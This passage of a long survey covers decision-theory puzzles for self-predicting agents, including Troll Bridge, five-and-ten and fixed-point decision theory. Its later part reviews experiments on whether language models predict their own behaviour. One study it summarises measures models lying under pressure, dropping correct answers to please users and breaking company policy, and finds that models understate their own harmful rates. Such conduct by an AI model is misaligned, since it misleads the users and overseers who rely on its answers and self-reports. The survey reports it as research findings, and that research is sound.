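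Demski accepted the second reading and answered that, under extra assumptions, a theorem prover with limited resources can still carry out a version of Löb's argument about itself. He cited Critch (2016), who proved a theorem of this kind in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. One consequence concerns a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperates only if it finds a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent will cooperate. If k is large enough, two copies of this program playing each other both find a proof and cooperate, even though each seems to need the other's proof first. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) developed a framework for such programs in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* and checked it in the proof assistant Lean.

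These results don't guarantee that every limited search will find the harmful proof. An agent that stops searching early enough will miss it, just as the program in *Embedded Agency* takes the $10 if it searches only briefly.

But the harmful proof can be very short. In Eisenstat's original example, which appears in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* and has no bridge or troll, action 1 yields 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if it can prove that doing so yields 10. If it searches proofs up to length n, the length of the proof that action 1 would yield 0 grows only logarithmically with n. Any proof that action 1 would yield 10 is longer than n, because otherwise the agent would find it and take action 1. Garrabrant had conjectured that when one proof about an untaken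 action is much shorter, it gives the action's genuine consequence, but in this example the much shorter proof gives the wrong consequence.

Another reader proposed that the agent should decide not to think about it. The agent could accept "I'm generally pretty reasonable, so I'll be fine if I cross" as a good enough reason and stop there, so it would never find the proof. Demski answered that the agent needs some way to know when to stop. The proof is short, so the agent may already have found it by the time it considers stopping. If it stops much earlier, its other beliefs won't have had time to become reliable.

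The same reader suggested that an agent could return to its earlier beliefs after finding a harmful proof and then think about something else. Demski doubted that this would restore real ignorance. If the agent remembers nothing, it will repeat the same reasoning. If it remembers to avoid a topic, it may work out why it is avoiding it.

Another defence is that the troll punishes a special rule, which an agent with natural uncertainty doesn't need. Every version in *Troll Bridge* depends on some form of the chicken rule. Demski describes the situation as a catch-22, because an agent with the rule is vulnerable to the troll, while an agent without it is vulnerable to the spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem, which Demski thinks are much more common. An agent whose uncertainty comes from an unfinished computation still has this problem if it accepts every proof it finds, because a proof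 about its choice could reduce one of its act credences to 0 before it has compared its options.

### Whether the reasoning is a mistake

Some readers thought the agent was right. One of them gave the proof-based argument: if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that it is consistent. But only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up, and the agent had better not cross.

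Demski agreed with this paraphrase but not that the reasoning is clearly sane, and compared it to a chess player's reasoning. Suppose a player sees that moving their queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves. They then reason that only poor players put their queen in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so they would bungle it too. The player has used the move as evidence about themselves before working out what it achieves.

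The reader replied that a rule of thumb against risking one's queen can be sensible for someone who isn't sure of the checkmate. After a long exchange, Demski conceded that it can make sense to expect bad moves to follow a move that looks foolish. But it is a mistake to reason in a circle, where the move looks foolish only because bad moves would follow, and the player expects those only because the move looks foolish. Demski was willing to consider that the proof-based agent might not be making this mistake, since it could never justify crossing anyway. The same defence doesn't apply to the probabilistic agent, because it could cross as a calculated risk, and nothing apart from the circular argument suggests that crossing is bad.

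Eisenstat argued that the reasoning runs backwards, from effect to cause. The agent's proof search causes its action, but the argument starts from the action and infers what the search must have found. This inference is valid, but it doesn't describe what the action would cause. CDT avoids such inferences by cutting the links that lead into the action. One commenter argued that someone watching the agent step onto the bridge is right to infer that its logic has failed and to expect an explosion, but that the agent itself should not use that inference to decide whether to cross.

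Demski also compares Troll Bridge with the smoking lesion, a standard objection to EDT. In that problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. In Troll Bridge, inconsistent logic corresponds to the lesion. Demski, who has often defended EDT against objections of this kind, says those defences work for the chess example but not for Troll Bridge.

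### Trusting proofs a little less

Step 3 requires the agent to be completely certain of whatever its system proves. If a proof raises its credence only to 0.999, an agent with a proof of B can still have a credence of 0.001 in crossing and getting +10. With an act credence of 0.5 for crossing, this makes little difference, and the expected value conditional on crossing is −9.96. But with an act credence of 0.0015, two-thirds of that credence is in a safe crossing, and the expected value is about +3.33. The system can then no longer prove that the agent would cross only for a dumb reason, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply and the argument for B fails.

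According to a comment on *Musings on Exploration*, Eisenstat pointed out that Löb's theorem fails if "provable" means "has a credence of at least 0.95". The theorem relies on combining "A implies B" with A to get B. If both have a credence of 0.95, B's credence is only guaranteed to be at least 0.9, which is below the threshold.

In 2018 a LessWrong contributor used this kind of gap to design a market that gets an agent across the bridge. In an ordinary logical inductor, a proof of B lets anyone profit without risk by betting on B, so even a poor trader can place an enormous bet and overwhelm those who favour crossing. The new market limits how many shares a trader can buy or sell, depending on its wealth. In this version, a safe crossing is worth 1, staying 0.5 and an explosion 0. One wealthy trader bets on crossing whenever its expected value falls below 0.51, and can keep that value above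 0.505 even if a proof of B appears. The agent therefore keeps crossing, and the bridge blows up only when the agent explores. In Garrabrant's example a wealthy trader kept the agent from the $10, but here a wealthy trader's persistent betting helps the agent.

The designer called this solution horribly hacky. It depends on an unproved claim that a trader who keeps making losing bets against a much richer one will almost never catch up. The market also isn't strictly a logical inductor, because some traders with rapidly growing bets can exploit it. It still has every desirable property that Garrabrant and colleagues prove for logical inductors.

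According to the same analysis, an agent whose credences jump to 1 as soon as it finds a proof probably ends up refusing to cross. Ordinary logical inductors appear able to fail too, but the analysis did not find that they probably do. It also cast doubt on Garrabrant's example, because if a proof of what the $10 pays appeared, enormous bets on it could overwhelm the wealthy trader there too.

Demski objects in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) that trusting proofs less is unprincipled. A reasoner that doesn't fully believe what it has proved offers free money to anyone who bets against it, so every ordinary standard for beliefs favours full trust in proofs. But full trust makes the agent's decision at the bridge much worse, even as it improves the agent's beliefs. Demski knows of no principle about beliefs that favours trusting proofs less, and would be more interested in the approach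 if someone found one. He proposes keeping counterfactual expectations separate from conditional ones, so that a proof of B need not lower the agent's estimate of the value of crossing.

A reader of *pitfalls with proofs*, a 2022 introduction to the problem, suggested a reason for the gap. Even an agent that intends to follow its proofs exactly should allow for random errors, so it might believe that a proof leads to the matching action only 99.9% of the time. This is reasonable, but it gives the agent little reason to expect a safe crossing. A random error that sends the agent onto the bridge seems like another dumb reason to cross, and the troll could punish that as well.

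### Agents that prove nothing

An ordinary reinforcement learner estimates the value of each action from the rewards it has received, without proving anything about itself. A troll that blows up the bridge whenever the learner explores can still mislead it. If the learner starts pessimistic about the bridge, it crosses only when exploring, gets −10 each time and stays pessimistic. But if it starts by expecting crossing to be good, it crosses deliberately, gets +10 and keeps crossing.

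*Musings on Exploration* argues that Troll Bridge is therefore an unfair test. An agent learns what causes what through random trials, and a troll that punishes them can defeat almost any method of exploring. Some methods overestimate the value of untried actions, and others add a bonus for what the agent might learn, but a troll could look for either feature in the agent's code. The post suggests that even a person might give up on the bridge if the troll blew it up whenever they thought, "I feel like doing something unusual."

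Demski accepts this for learners that do no logical reasoning, and gives two tests for a genuine Troll Bridge problem. The agent must refuse to cross whatever beliefs it starts with, and it must still seem that it could simply cross and be fine. A troll that punishes exploration fails the first test, because the optimistic learner still crosses. A harsher troll could also punish any crossing that a record of earlier safe crossings doesn't justify. No learner could then build such a record, so none would learn to cross, but this troll fails the second test. Demski compares these learners to someone who stops putting a hand in the fire after getting burned every time.

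## Decision rules that allow the agent to know its choice

In the troll bridge problem, an agent can be unsure whether it will cross and still badly misjudge what would happen if it did. If uncertainty doesn't guarantee good estimates, perhaps an agent can do without it. The short forum post *On decision-prediction fixed points* started a debate about whether it can. Its author held that counterfactual reasoning makes no sense without uncertainty, because anyone who knows exactly what a program does and supposes that it does something else has assumed a contradiction. A reader replied that they could know exactly what a tic-tac-toe program will do and still ask what would happen if it made a different move, and that they could do the same with their own actions.

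The reader's question about tic-tac-toe has an answer because the rules of the game determine what follows from every move, including the moves the program doesn't make. An agent that knows its own choice needs something that determines what would follow from each of its possible actions. Demski has proposed two candidates, and Jessica Taylor has proposed another.

### Separate beliefs about what would happen

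In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski proposes that beliefs about what would happen if the agent took an action should be a basic kind of belief, which the agent doesn't calculate from its credences. He writes C(A | B) for "if B were true, A would be true". The most permissive version of the theory needs only one axiom:

If C(A | B) and B are both true, then A is true.

An agent certain that it will take the $5 can therefore still believe that it would get $10 if it took the $10, and it never divides by its act credence. It can keep this counterfactual belief even if it has proved the if-then statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing", which is true of any agent that takes the $5. The spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem relied on the agent taking the $5 as soon as it found the proof. This agent need not do that, and it doesn't need the chicken rule either.

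The axiom also permits the agent to believe that taking the $10 would bring nothing. Demski compares this to probability theory, whose axioms require beliefs to be consistent with each other but don't determine which beliefs to start with. He expects experiments to correct bad starting beliefs. Suppose an agent faces the two bills every day, and assigns 1% credence to the $10 bill paying $10 and 99% to it paying nothing. Trying the $10 once costs the agent an expected $4.90. If the bill does pay $10, the agent then earns $5 more on every later day, so the test is worth making if the agent expects more than 98 further days.

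This agent explores because it expects to profit from what it learns, and it can know in advance that it will explore. It won't explore if it thinks taking the $10 might kill it, which is why Demski prefers this approach to forced exploration. But an agent that chooses between the two bills only once has no later chance to profit from what it learns, so it keeps whatever belief it started with.

### A bet against agents whose estimates disagree

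Demski thinks the permissive version is wrong because a bookmaker can take money from an agent whose counterfactual expectation of an action differs from its conditional expectation.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.1 in taking the $10. Its conditional expectation for taking the $10 is $10, but its counterfactual expectation is only $4, so it is going to take the $5. A bookmaker offers to sell it a contract. If the agent takes the $10, the bookmaker pays it the amount it wins minus $4 (if it wins less than $4, the agent pays the bookmaker the difference). If the agent takes the $5, the bookmaker pays nothing and keeps the price of the contract.

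1. Before choosing, the agent treats its action like any other uncertain event and uses its conditional expectation. The contract is worth 0.1 × ($10 − $4) = 60 cents to it, so it gladly pays 40 cents.
2. While choosing, it uses counterfactual expectations. If it took the $10, it would expect to win $4, so the contract would pay nothing. If it took the $5, the contract would be void. It therefore accepts 20 cents to sell the contract back.

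The agent has lost 20 cents whichever bill it takes, and it learned nothing between the two offers. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents two related cases. In one, an agent that follows CDT makes a single choice that loses money on average, and in the other, a sequence of offers makes the loss certain.

The argument weakens as the action becomes less likely. If the agent's credence that it will take the $10 is 0.001, the contract is worth 0.6 cents to it, and the bookmaker can take no more than that without raising the stakes. If the agent's credence is 1/2ⁿ on day n, the credences add up to 1, and its losses on contracts of this size total at most $6. A logical inductor only has to avoid unlimited losses, so by a similar standard this agent could keep its two conflicting estimates forever. Demski's first version of the argument, *Dutch-Booking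 CDT* (2019), accepts that a gap between the estimates becomes more tenable as the action becomes less likely.

At a credence of 0, the argument fails. The ratio formula gives the agent no conditional expectation of the $10, and the agent won't pay anything for a contract it is sure will be void. The bookmaker could instead pay the agent to accept an unfavourable contract, but that contract would be void too. An agent certain of taking the $5 therefore has to make its two estimates agree only for the $5, but the five-and-ten problem is about its estimate of the $10.

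Agreement also doesn't make an estimate right. A commenter on Demski's first version described an agent choosing between two paths. It loses nothing by going left and 10 units of utility by going right. The agent would go right only if a cosmic ray scrambled its circuits, which would lose it another 1,000. Its conditional expectation of going right is therefore −1,010, and its counterfactual expectation is −10. As in the loose-wire case, the counterfactual expectation is the better guide to what would happen if the agent went right on purpose.

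The commenter doubted that the argument works here, because a bet large enough to tempt the agent to go right would also change why it goes there. Demski answered that a bookmaker could use much smaller bets, and calculated a loss of less than a millionth of a unit. Such a small loss seems a poor reason to give up the better estimate. The bets also give the agent no evidence about which figure is correct, since it almost never goes right and the bets almost never pay out.

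### What the agent learns about the other option

In the version Demski favours, extra constraints make the conditional and counterfactual expectations agree in the situations an agent actually meets. The agent still doesn't calculate one from the other, so they can differ within a hypothetical argument like the one at the troll's bridge. In that argument, the agent supposes it has proved that crossing is bad. This lowers the conditional expectation of crossing, but under the same supposition the agent could cross anyway because its counterfactual expectation is still high. The proof then fails, so the conditional expectation can be high as well.

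*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* uses Newcomb's problem to show why the permissive version doesn't bring about this agreement. The predictor is perfect, and one box holds $1 while the other holds either $10 or nothing. Let q be the agent's credence that it will take one box. At first, the agent mostly believes that its choice can't affect the contents, so it expects $10 × q from taking one box and $1 more from taking both. A rival hypothesis is that it would get $10 from taking one box and $1 from taking both.

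Suppose the agent takes one box, perhaps as an experiment, and finds $10. The axiom requires its estimate for one box to rise to $10. But its main hypothesis now implies that it would have got $11 by taking both boxes, and nothing it sees will contradict that. A bet on what would have happened still counts when the agent does something else, so anyone who bet on the rival hypothesis probably loses for good. The agent can keep preferring both boxes, although it gets only $1 whenever it takes them.

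Demski suggests two repairs but had not worked out either in detail. One is to add axioms that connect counterfactual beliefs more closely to experience. The other is to build these beliefs from contracts that are void when the agent takes a different action, but whose prices don't have to follow every proof about that action. He thinks the second would probably still need the chicken rule, so it would bring back the uncertainty that separate counterfactual beliefs were supposed to make unnecessary.

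### Choosing among predictions that come true

Self-fulfilling predictions cause the trouble in the five-and-ten problem, but in *FixDT* (2023) Demski makes them the agent's way of choosing. The name is short for fixed-point decision theory, and Demski credits the ideas to several people, with Garrabrant and Eisenstat first. The agent starts without fixed credences about what it will do. It has a function b, which takes any set of credences p and returns the credences that would be accurate if the agent held p. The agent has to follow two rules:

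- It may settle only on credences for which b(p) = p, so that its prediction comes true if it holds it.
- Among these fixed points, it picks the one with the highest expected utility.

The agent's body then acts on the prediction. Suppose a robot has credence p that it will take the $10, and its arm reads this credence and takes the $10 with probability 3p² − 2p³.

| Credence in taking the $10 | Chance that the arm takes it | Fixed point? | Expected winnings |
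|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | $5 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | no | not considered |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | $7.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | no | not considered |
| 1 | 1 | yes | $10 |

The robot settles on p = 1, so it is certain that it will take the $10, and it does. As in James Joyce's model, holding the belief makes it true. The robot evaluated the $5 by considering p = 0, a complete alternative set of credences in which it is certain of taking the $5. Each figure in the last column is an ordinary expectation, so the robot never conditions on something it gives a credence of 0.

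The method assumes that b is right about what each bill pays. Suppose b wrongly implies that the $10 will pay nothing if the robot is certain of taking it. The robot then regards "I take the $10 and get nothing" as the fixed point at p = 1. It prefers p = 0, takes the $5 and gets the $5 it predicted, so the spurious counterfactual remains in b. *agents as webs of beliefs* (2026), a post that builds on Demski's, likewise objects that picking the best fixed point brings back issues like the five-and-ten problem.

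### Predictions the agent cannot test

Experience may not correct b, because the agent sees only which bill it took, not which credences would have been accurate. Demski shows how a false belief can persist under these conditions, and his example also applies to the robot.

Suppose the robot gives equal weight to two hypotheses about its arm. The true one is the formula above, and the false one is that the arm takes the $10 with probability p/2. Averaging them, the robot expects that at p = 1 its arm will take the $10 only 75% of the time. So p = 1 no longer looks like a fixed point, which leaves only p = 0. The robot therefore takes the $5. Both hypotheses predicted this, so the robot has no reason to shift weight from one to the other.

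The robot can't try out p = 1, because the first rule forbids it to hold a credence that it believes to be inaccurate. Demski acknowledged in the discussion that exploration can't confirm a fixed point that the agent didn't already believe in. One reader thought this was no more of a problem than the fact that nobody will ever check whether doing a handstand under a full moon, with a burning banknote between the toes, brings about utopia. Demski agreed that the two cases are alike and thought that such difficulties may be unavoidable. The comparison is less reassuring when the untested action is as ordinary as taking a $10 bill.

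The robot can correct a weaker false belief. If the false hypothesis has a weight of one-tenth, the robot finds a fixed point at about p = 0.94. Its arm then takes the $10 about 99% of the time, while the false hypothesis predicted 47%, so that hypothesis loses weight. The robot can learn this because p = 1 is an attractive fixed point, meaning that when its credence is near 1, the frequency with which the arm takes the $10 is even nearer. The fixed point at 0.5 is repulsive, because that frequency is further from 0.5 than the credence is. Demski expects that agents can learn attractive fixed points but not repulsive ones, and warns that the repulsive ones may be the better choices.

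A reviewer of *FixDT* worked out a model in which an agent observes two systems, one that responds to its predictions and one that behaves like a fair coin. As long as the agent uses attractive fixed points, it can tell from its record which system follows its predictions, and it learns to control that one.

A designer could make good actions attractive by building an arm that shifts the robot's credences towards better outcomes before acting on them. Demski objects that the arm would then need some intelligence, and the designer might as well let it make the whole decision. This would lead back to ordinary decision theory.

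*Agents as webs of beliefs* replaces the search for the best fixed point with a slight upward pressure on the agent's credences in the things it wants. In the post's example, someone has a 36% chance of winning a race if they train and a 4% chance if they don't. Evidence fixes these two figures, but the person's belief about whether they will train is self-fulfilling. Upward pressure on "I will win" therefore mostly raises their credence in "I will train", possibly almost to 1.

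With the two bills, the same pressure could raise the robot's credence in taking the $10. But the arm described above turns any credence below 0.5 into a probability of taking the $10 that is lower than that credence. A robot that starts at 0.1 would drift down to nearly 0, and a slight pressure would not stop it. The post concedes that agents of this kind might get stuck in a poor equilibrium. The pressure would also push the robot toward the $5 if it thought the $10 was worth only $1.

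### Supposing a different program

Taylor's proposal changes what the agent supposes about its own code. In her example, a robot's code outputs X. She holds that if the robot had taken Y, it would have had different source code and would have read that code when it looked. The robot therefore doesn't have to reason about a logically impossible world.

An agent whose code returns 5 evaluates taking the $10 by supposing that it has a different program, one that returns 10. The world pays such a program $10. The spurious proof depends on the agent's actual code, so it doesn't apply to the other program. Taylor concludes that the agent doesn't need the chicken rule.

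The agent has to give up the assumption that what it has already seen is independent of what it does next, because if it were to act differently, it would have seen different code. It also needs a model of the world that predicts what an agent would see under any given policy, meaning a complete plan of what to do after each possible observation.

The main objection is that infinitely many programs return 10. One commenter suggested using the program most like the agent's own, with an exception added for this decision. But another program might return 10 because it has a goal other than money, or because a fault makes it take the $10 and tear it up. These programs would also have different histories. Taylor accepted that if the robot had different code, its programmers must have written something different, and that the differences would eventually trace back to things like initial conditions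 or random events.

Demski pointed out that the choice of program can change which bill looks better. Suppose an agent has learned over many rounds that the $10 is the better choice, and it now considers what would happen if it took the $5. A program that still takes the $5 after that experience is strange, and the most likely worlds containing it may be strange too. If taking the $5 would pay $100 in a tenth of these worlds and $5 in the rest, its expected payoff is 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $5 = $14.50. This is more than $10, so the agent takes the $5 in the real world and gets $5.

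Taylor replied that keeping the code fixed has an even stranger result, because a perfect maximiser then picks the worse bill. An agent that decides to take the $5 on its hundredth round should expect to learn that it was never a pure maximiser. She compared this to the smoking lesion. Demski found the approach more plausible after this exchange but still expected his objection to hold. Taylor's comparison seems to support him, since the agent at the bridge also comes to expect an explosion by treating its action as evidence about itself.

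### Where the counterfactuals go

None of these proposals removes the need for counterfactuals. Demski's first proposal makes them a basic kind of belief. FixDT puts them in b, which describes what would happen if the agent held various beliefs. Demski calls the true version of b the actual counterfactual relationship between an agent's probabilities and reality, and admits that this idea is metaphysically questionable. Taylor replaces the question "what would happen if this code returned 10?" with "which code would I have had, and in what kind of world?"

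The proposals differ in how far an agent can check its answers. An agent with separate counterfactual beliefs can test what the $10 pays by taking it. A FixDT agent can test the self-predictions it already considers possible. An agent that follows Taylor's proposal can learn what policies like its own lead to, but it can never observe what would have happened if its programmers had given it different code.

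Some of Demski's later work again relies on the agent not knowing its choice. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an agent would have no reason to rewrite its own decision rule. Their agent evaluates an action by conditioning on the statement that its policy takes that action. They explain that this statement is neither a contradiction nor a tautology if the agent doesn't know the details of its policy. In their main result, the agent knows that its actions come from a particular decision rule but need not know which actions the rule will select.

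The same result requires the agent's estimate of how well its rule will do to be at least as high as its estimate for any specific action. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and consider this requirement a weakness of the proof. They suggest extending logical induction to supply the credences such an agent would need, but have only conjectures about how to do it.

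## How well language models predict their own behaviour

A logical inductor that always takes the $5 becomes almost certain that it will, but only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. Language models are reasoners in practical use, and researchers can ask one to predict what it will do and then check the prediction. A language model is a program that has learned from a huge body of text to assign a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating.

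A model's accurate prediction of its own behaviour may come from privileged access, meaning information in its internal states that an outside observer lacks. It may also come from knowing how AI systems usually behave, just as Lloyd's wife could predict his lunch order from his habits. Accuracy alone does not show which source the model used, so experimenters check whether another predictor with the same evidence does equally well. The source makes no difference to premise 2 of the bounded-reasoner reply, because a forecast based on statistics can bring an act credence as close to 0 or 1 as one based on privileged access.

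### Predicting an answer before giving it

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, devised the comparison that much later work builds on. They showed a model a prompt and asked it to predict some property of its answer, such as the second character, whether the next number it gave in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to respond at once, without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then ran the original prompt separately and compared the model's actual answer with its prediction.

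The researchers compared the models with a baseline that ignores the prompt and always guesses the most common answer to that type of question. Before further training, the models did about as well as this baseline. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. GPT-4o's average accuracy on sets of prompts it had not trained on rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

To test for privileged access, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the first one's behaviour, using the same number of examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. With more training data, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. They also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, with no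 new examples of self-prediction. Where its answers changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7% of the time.

One proposed explanation is that the model simulates itself by working out internally what it would answer, then reporting the second character of that answer. This would explain why models could not beat the baseline when asked to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story they would write. A model can compute one word in a single pass through its network, but not a whole story, so the computation needed for self-simulation limits language models too.

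The advantage over other models also disappeared when models predicted whether they would give in to a hint or to a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%, against a baseline of 50%. These predictions are more accurate than those about second characters, but they are not evidence of privileged access.

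### Later tests of answers and choices

Some models have an advantage in predicting themselves even without special training. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to predict a specific word in their next reply, from the first word to the tenth. The models were right between 38% and 60% of the time. Across all the study's tasks, models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them, by a margin that would arise by chance about one time in fifty.

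In the same study, models were asked which side of an ethical dilemma they would take after reasoning about it at length. GPT-5.2's forecasts were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers to the dilemmas were. A model can therefore make a useful forecast of its conclusion before it deliberates. It is less clear that the model is predicting its own behaviour. Naphade and colleagues examined the internals of a smaller model and found that asking for a forecast spread its attention over more of the dilemma. They conjecture that this leads to a more careful analysis, in which case the model may just be giving a better quick answer.

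Models have more trouble predicting their own choices when nothing in the situation favours one answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier test by Rudolf Laine and colleagues, in which two decision rules applied equally well to a scenario and each model had to predict which one it would use. All the models did only slightly better than chance, although several predicted their outputs fairly well in other tasks.

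*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test of whether models can identify what causes their behaviour. An AI agent looked for odd behaviour in a model's replies, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers then asked models whether a given edit would change their behaviour, and scored the answers against the edit's actual effect.

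Training on such cases improved the models' forecasts considerably and brought them roughly level with those of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model shown the same conversations. Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on each other's cases. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so the researchers found no evidence that the models had privileged access to their own behaviour.

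Other results suggest the opposite. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its own answer helps others predict its behaviour more than an explanation by another model, even a stronger one. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to describe their own internal computations do so more accurately than other models trained to describe them. But in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models did no better than chance, or than other models judging the same text, at judging how much randomness had gone into their own writing. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

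Some of the positive results may have a simpler explanation. In some experiments, researchers compute labels from a model's internal states and test whether the model can learn to predict them. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, showed that simple classifiers given only the input text predicted such labels just as well. They accept that Binder's results do involve privileged access, but point out that a model simulating its own answer need not represent anything about its own thinking. That distinction matters for theories of introspection, but an agent that works out its choice early and reads it off has an accurate forecast whether or not it represents its own thinking.

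### What random sampling does to a forecast

Even a perfect self-predictor would sometimes be wrong, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The network gives each possible next word a score s, and a setting called the temperature, T, determines how the scores become probabilities:

P(word i) = e^(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/T)

When T is close to 0, the model almost always picks the word with the highest score. As T rises, the probabilities become more equal.

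Binder and colleagues give the example of a model that, asked to name an animal, says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A single guess made in advance can't be right more often than the model gives its most likely answer, so nobody can correctly predict the animal more than 60% of the time, however much they know about the model. The guess that its second letter is "a" will be right 70% of the time, because "cat" and "bat" share that letter. If these are the probabilities at a temperature of 1, the chance of "cat" is about 78% at a temperature of 0.5 and 47% at 2.

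This limit can be severe. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) put 296 questions to a small forecasting model, ten times each, at a range of temperatures. The share of its answers that matched its most common answer to the same question fell from 66% at the lowest temperature to 30% at about 1.6, while the accuracy of its answers stayed near 37% throughout. At the higher temperature, even a perfect self-predictor allowed one guess per question would therefore have been right only about 30% of the time.

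Binder and colleagues scored the forecasts behind the 49% accuracy in *Looking Inward* at a temperature of 0, so sampling does not explain that figure. They also compared the models' forecasts with the range of answers at a temperature of 1. In one task, Llama's forecast probabilities differed from the true frequencies by an average of 23 percentage points before training and 8.7 afterwards. Forecasting probabilities avoids the limit on single guesses, because a forecast of "60% cat" is exactly right if the model answers "cat" 60% of the time.

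A credence of 60% is well within the range that premise 2 requires, and it is justified, much like a logical inductor's credence about an unpredictable digit of π. But sampling keeps a model unsure mainly about options that it scores almost equally. Suppose a model chooses between two bills with a single word and scores the $10 higher by 0.5. At a temperature of 1, it takes the $5 about 38% of the time. If the difference is 10, it takes the $5 about once in 22,000 choices, and doubling the temperature raises this only to about once in 150.

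### Forecasting success at a task

A model may be able to predict whether it will succeed at a task without knowing in detail what it will do. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 programming problems before trying it. Every model overestimated its overall success rate, but most were better than chance, though far from perfect, at predicting which problems they would solve.

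In a second experiment, the models received nine offers of work in a row, gaining $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. The researchers chose problems so that each model could solve about half of them. After seeing their failures, some models became less confident, but all of them still predicted that they would succeed more than half the time. Given those forecasts, their decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational.

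Models' forecasts of their own success do not reliably improve as a task goes on, even though less of it remains to predict. Barkan and colleagues asked models for a new forecast after every step of 499 longer software tasks. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) similarly reports that agents that had seen a finished solution predicted success less accurately than agents that had not yet started.

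Forecasts of success can look better than they are because some tasks are harder for everyone. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates the difficulty of a task from the outcome of a particular attempt. Its agents, built on a model with 7 billion parameters, tried each simulated household task several times and stated their confidence during each attempt. The study measures how often an agent was more confident in a success than in a failure, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

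When the success and the failure came from different tasks, the score was about 0.83 within the first few steps. When both were attempts at the same task, the score before the first step was 0.53 in one condition and 0.40 in another. The agents could recognise a hard task but could not tell which attempt at it would work. Their score rose to 0.65 over the whole attempt. A rule based only on how many steps the agent had taken did better, scoring 0.75 and 0.68 in the two conditions.

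In the five-and-ten problem, a forecast of success corresponds more closely to an estimate of what the $10 pays than to a prediction that the agent will take it. Overconfidence about success is therefore more relevant to premise 4 than to premise 2.

### Tendencies and the weights behind a choice

A third line of research examines how well models predict their general habits. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often twelve model versions behaved in certain ways across nine sets of tests, on topics such as bias, lying under pressure and breaking company policy. In the sycophancy test, for instance, they recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each exam subject when a user objected. They then asked each model to predict its rates and calculated the correlation between the predictions and the results, where 1 means the predictions track the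 differences perfectly and 0 means they don't track them at all.

| Information given | Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | the model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | the model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's past behaviour | the model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's past behaviour | a different model | 0.28 |
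| The exact test questions | the model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | the model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | other models, each about itself | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | their average, without asking any model | 0.53 |

Predictions improved when the model had more information, but not when it was asked about itself. When a model was given the exact questions, its predictions fitted other models almost as well as they fitted the model itself (0.25 against 0.27). Models do differ, especially in how they follow company policies, so the predictions could have been more specific to each model. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models were describing AI assistants in general. Naming the model did lower the predicted rate of harmful behaviour by about 15 percentage points compared with the same question about a generic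 agent.

Training can teach a model to predict individual answers without teaching it to predict its general tendencies. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder's training on newer models, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting properties of its answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, against a baseline of 43.2%. The correlation for its predictions about its general tendencies rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that the network already computes a particular answer, so training only has to connect the prediction to that result, whereas no single computation contains a rate across many situations. They have not tested this hypothesis inside a model.

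Models do better with preferences that researchers have just given them. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 characters, each shopping for a different type of thing, and gave each character random weights for five features of the purchase. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a flat and might care a lot about ceiling height and dislike natural light. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the characters' choices but never showed them the weights. They then used the models' new choices to work out which weights the models had learned, and asked the models in separate conversations to state those weights.

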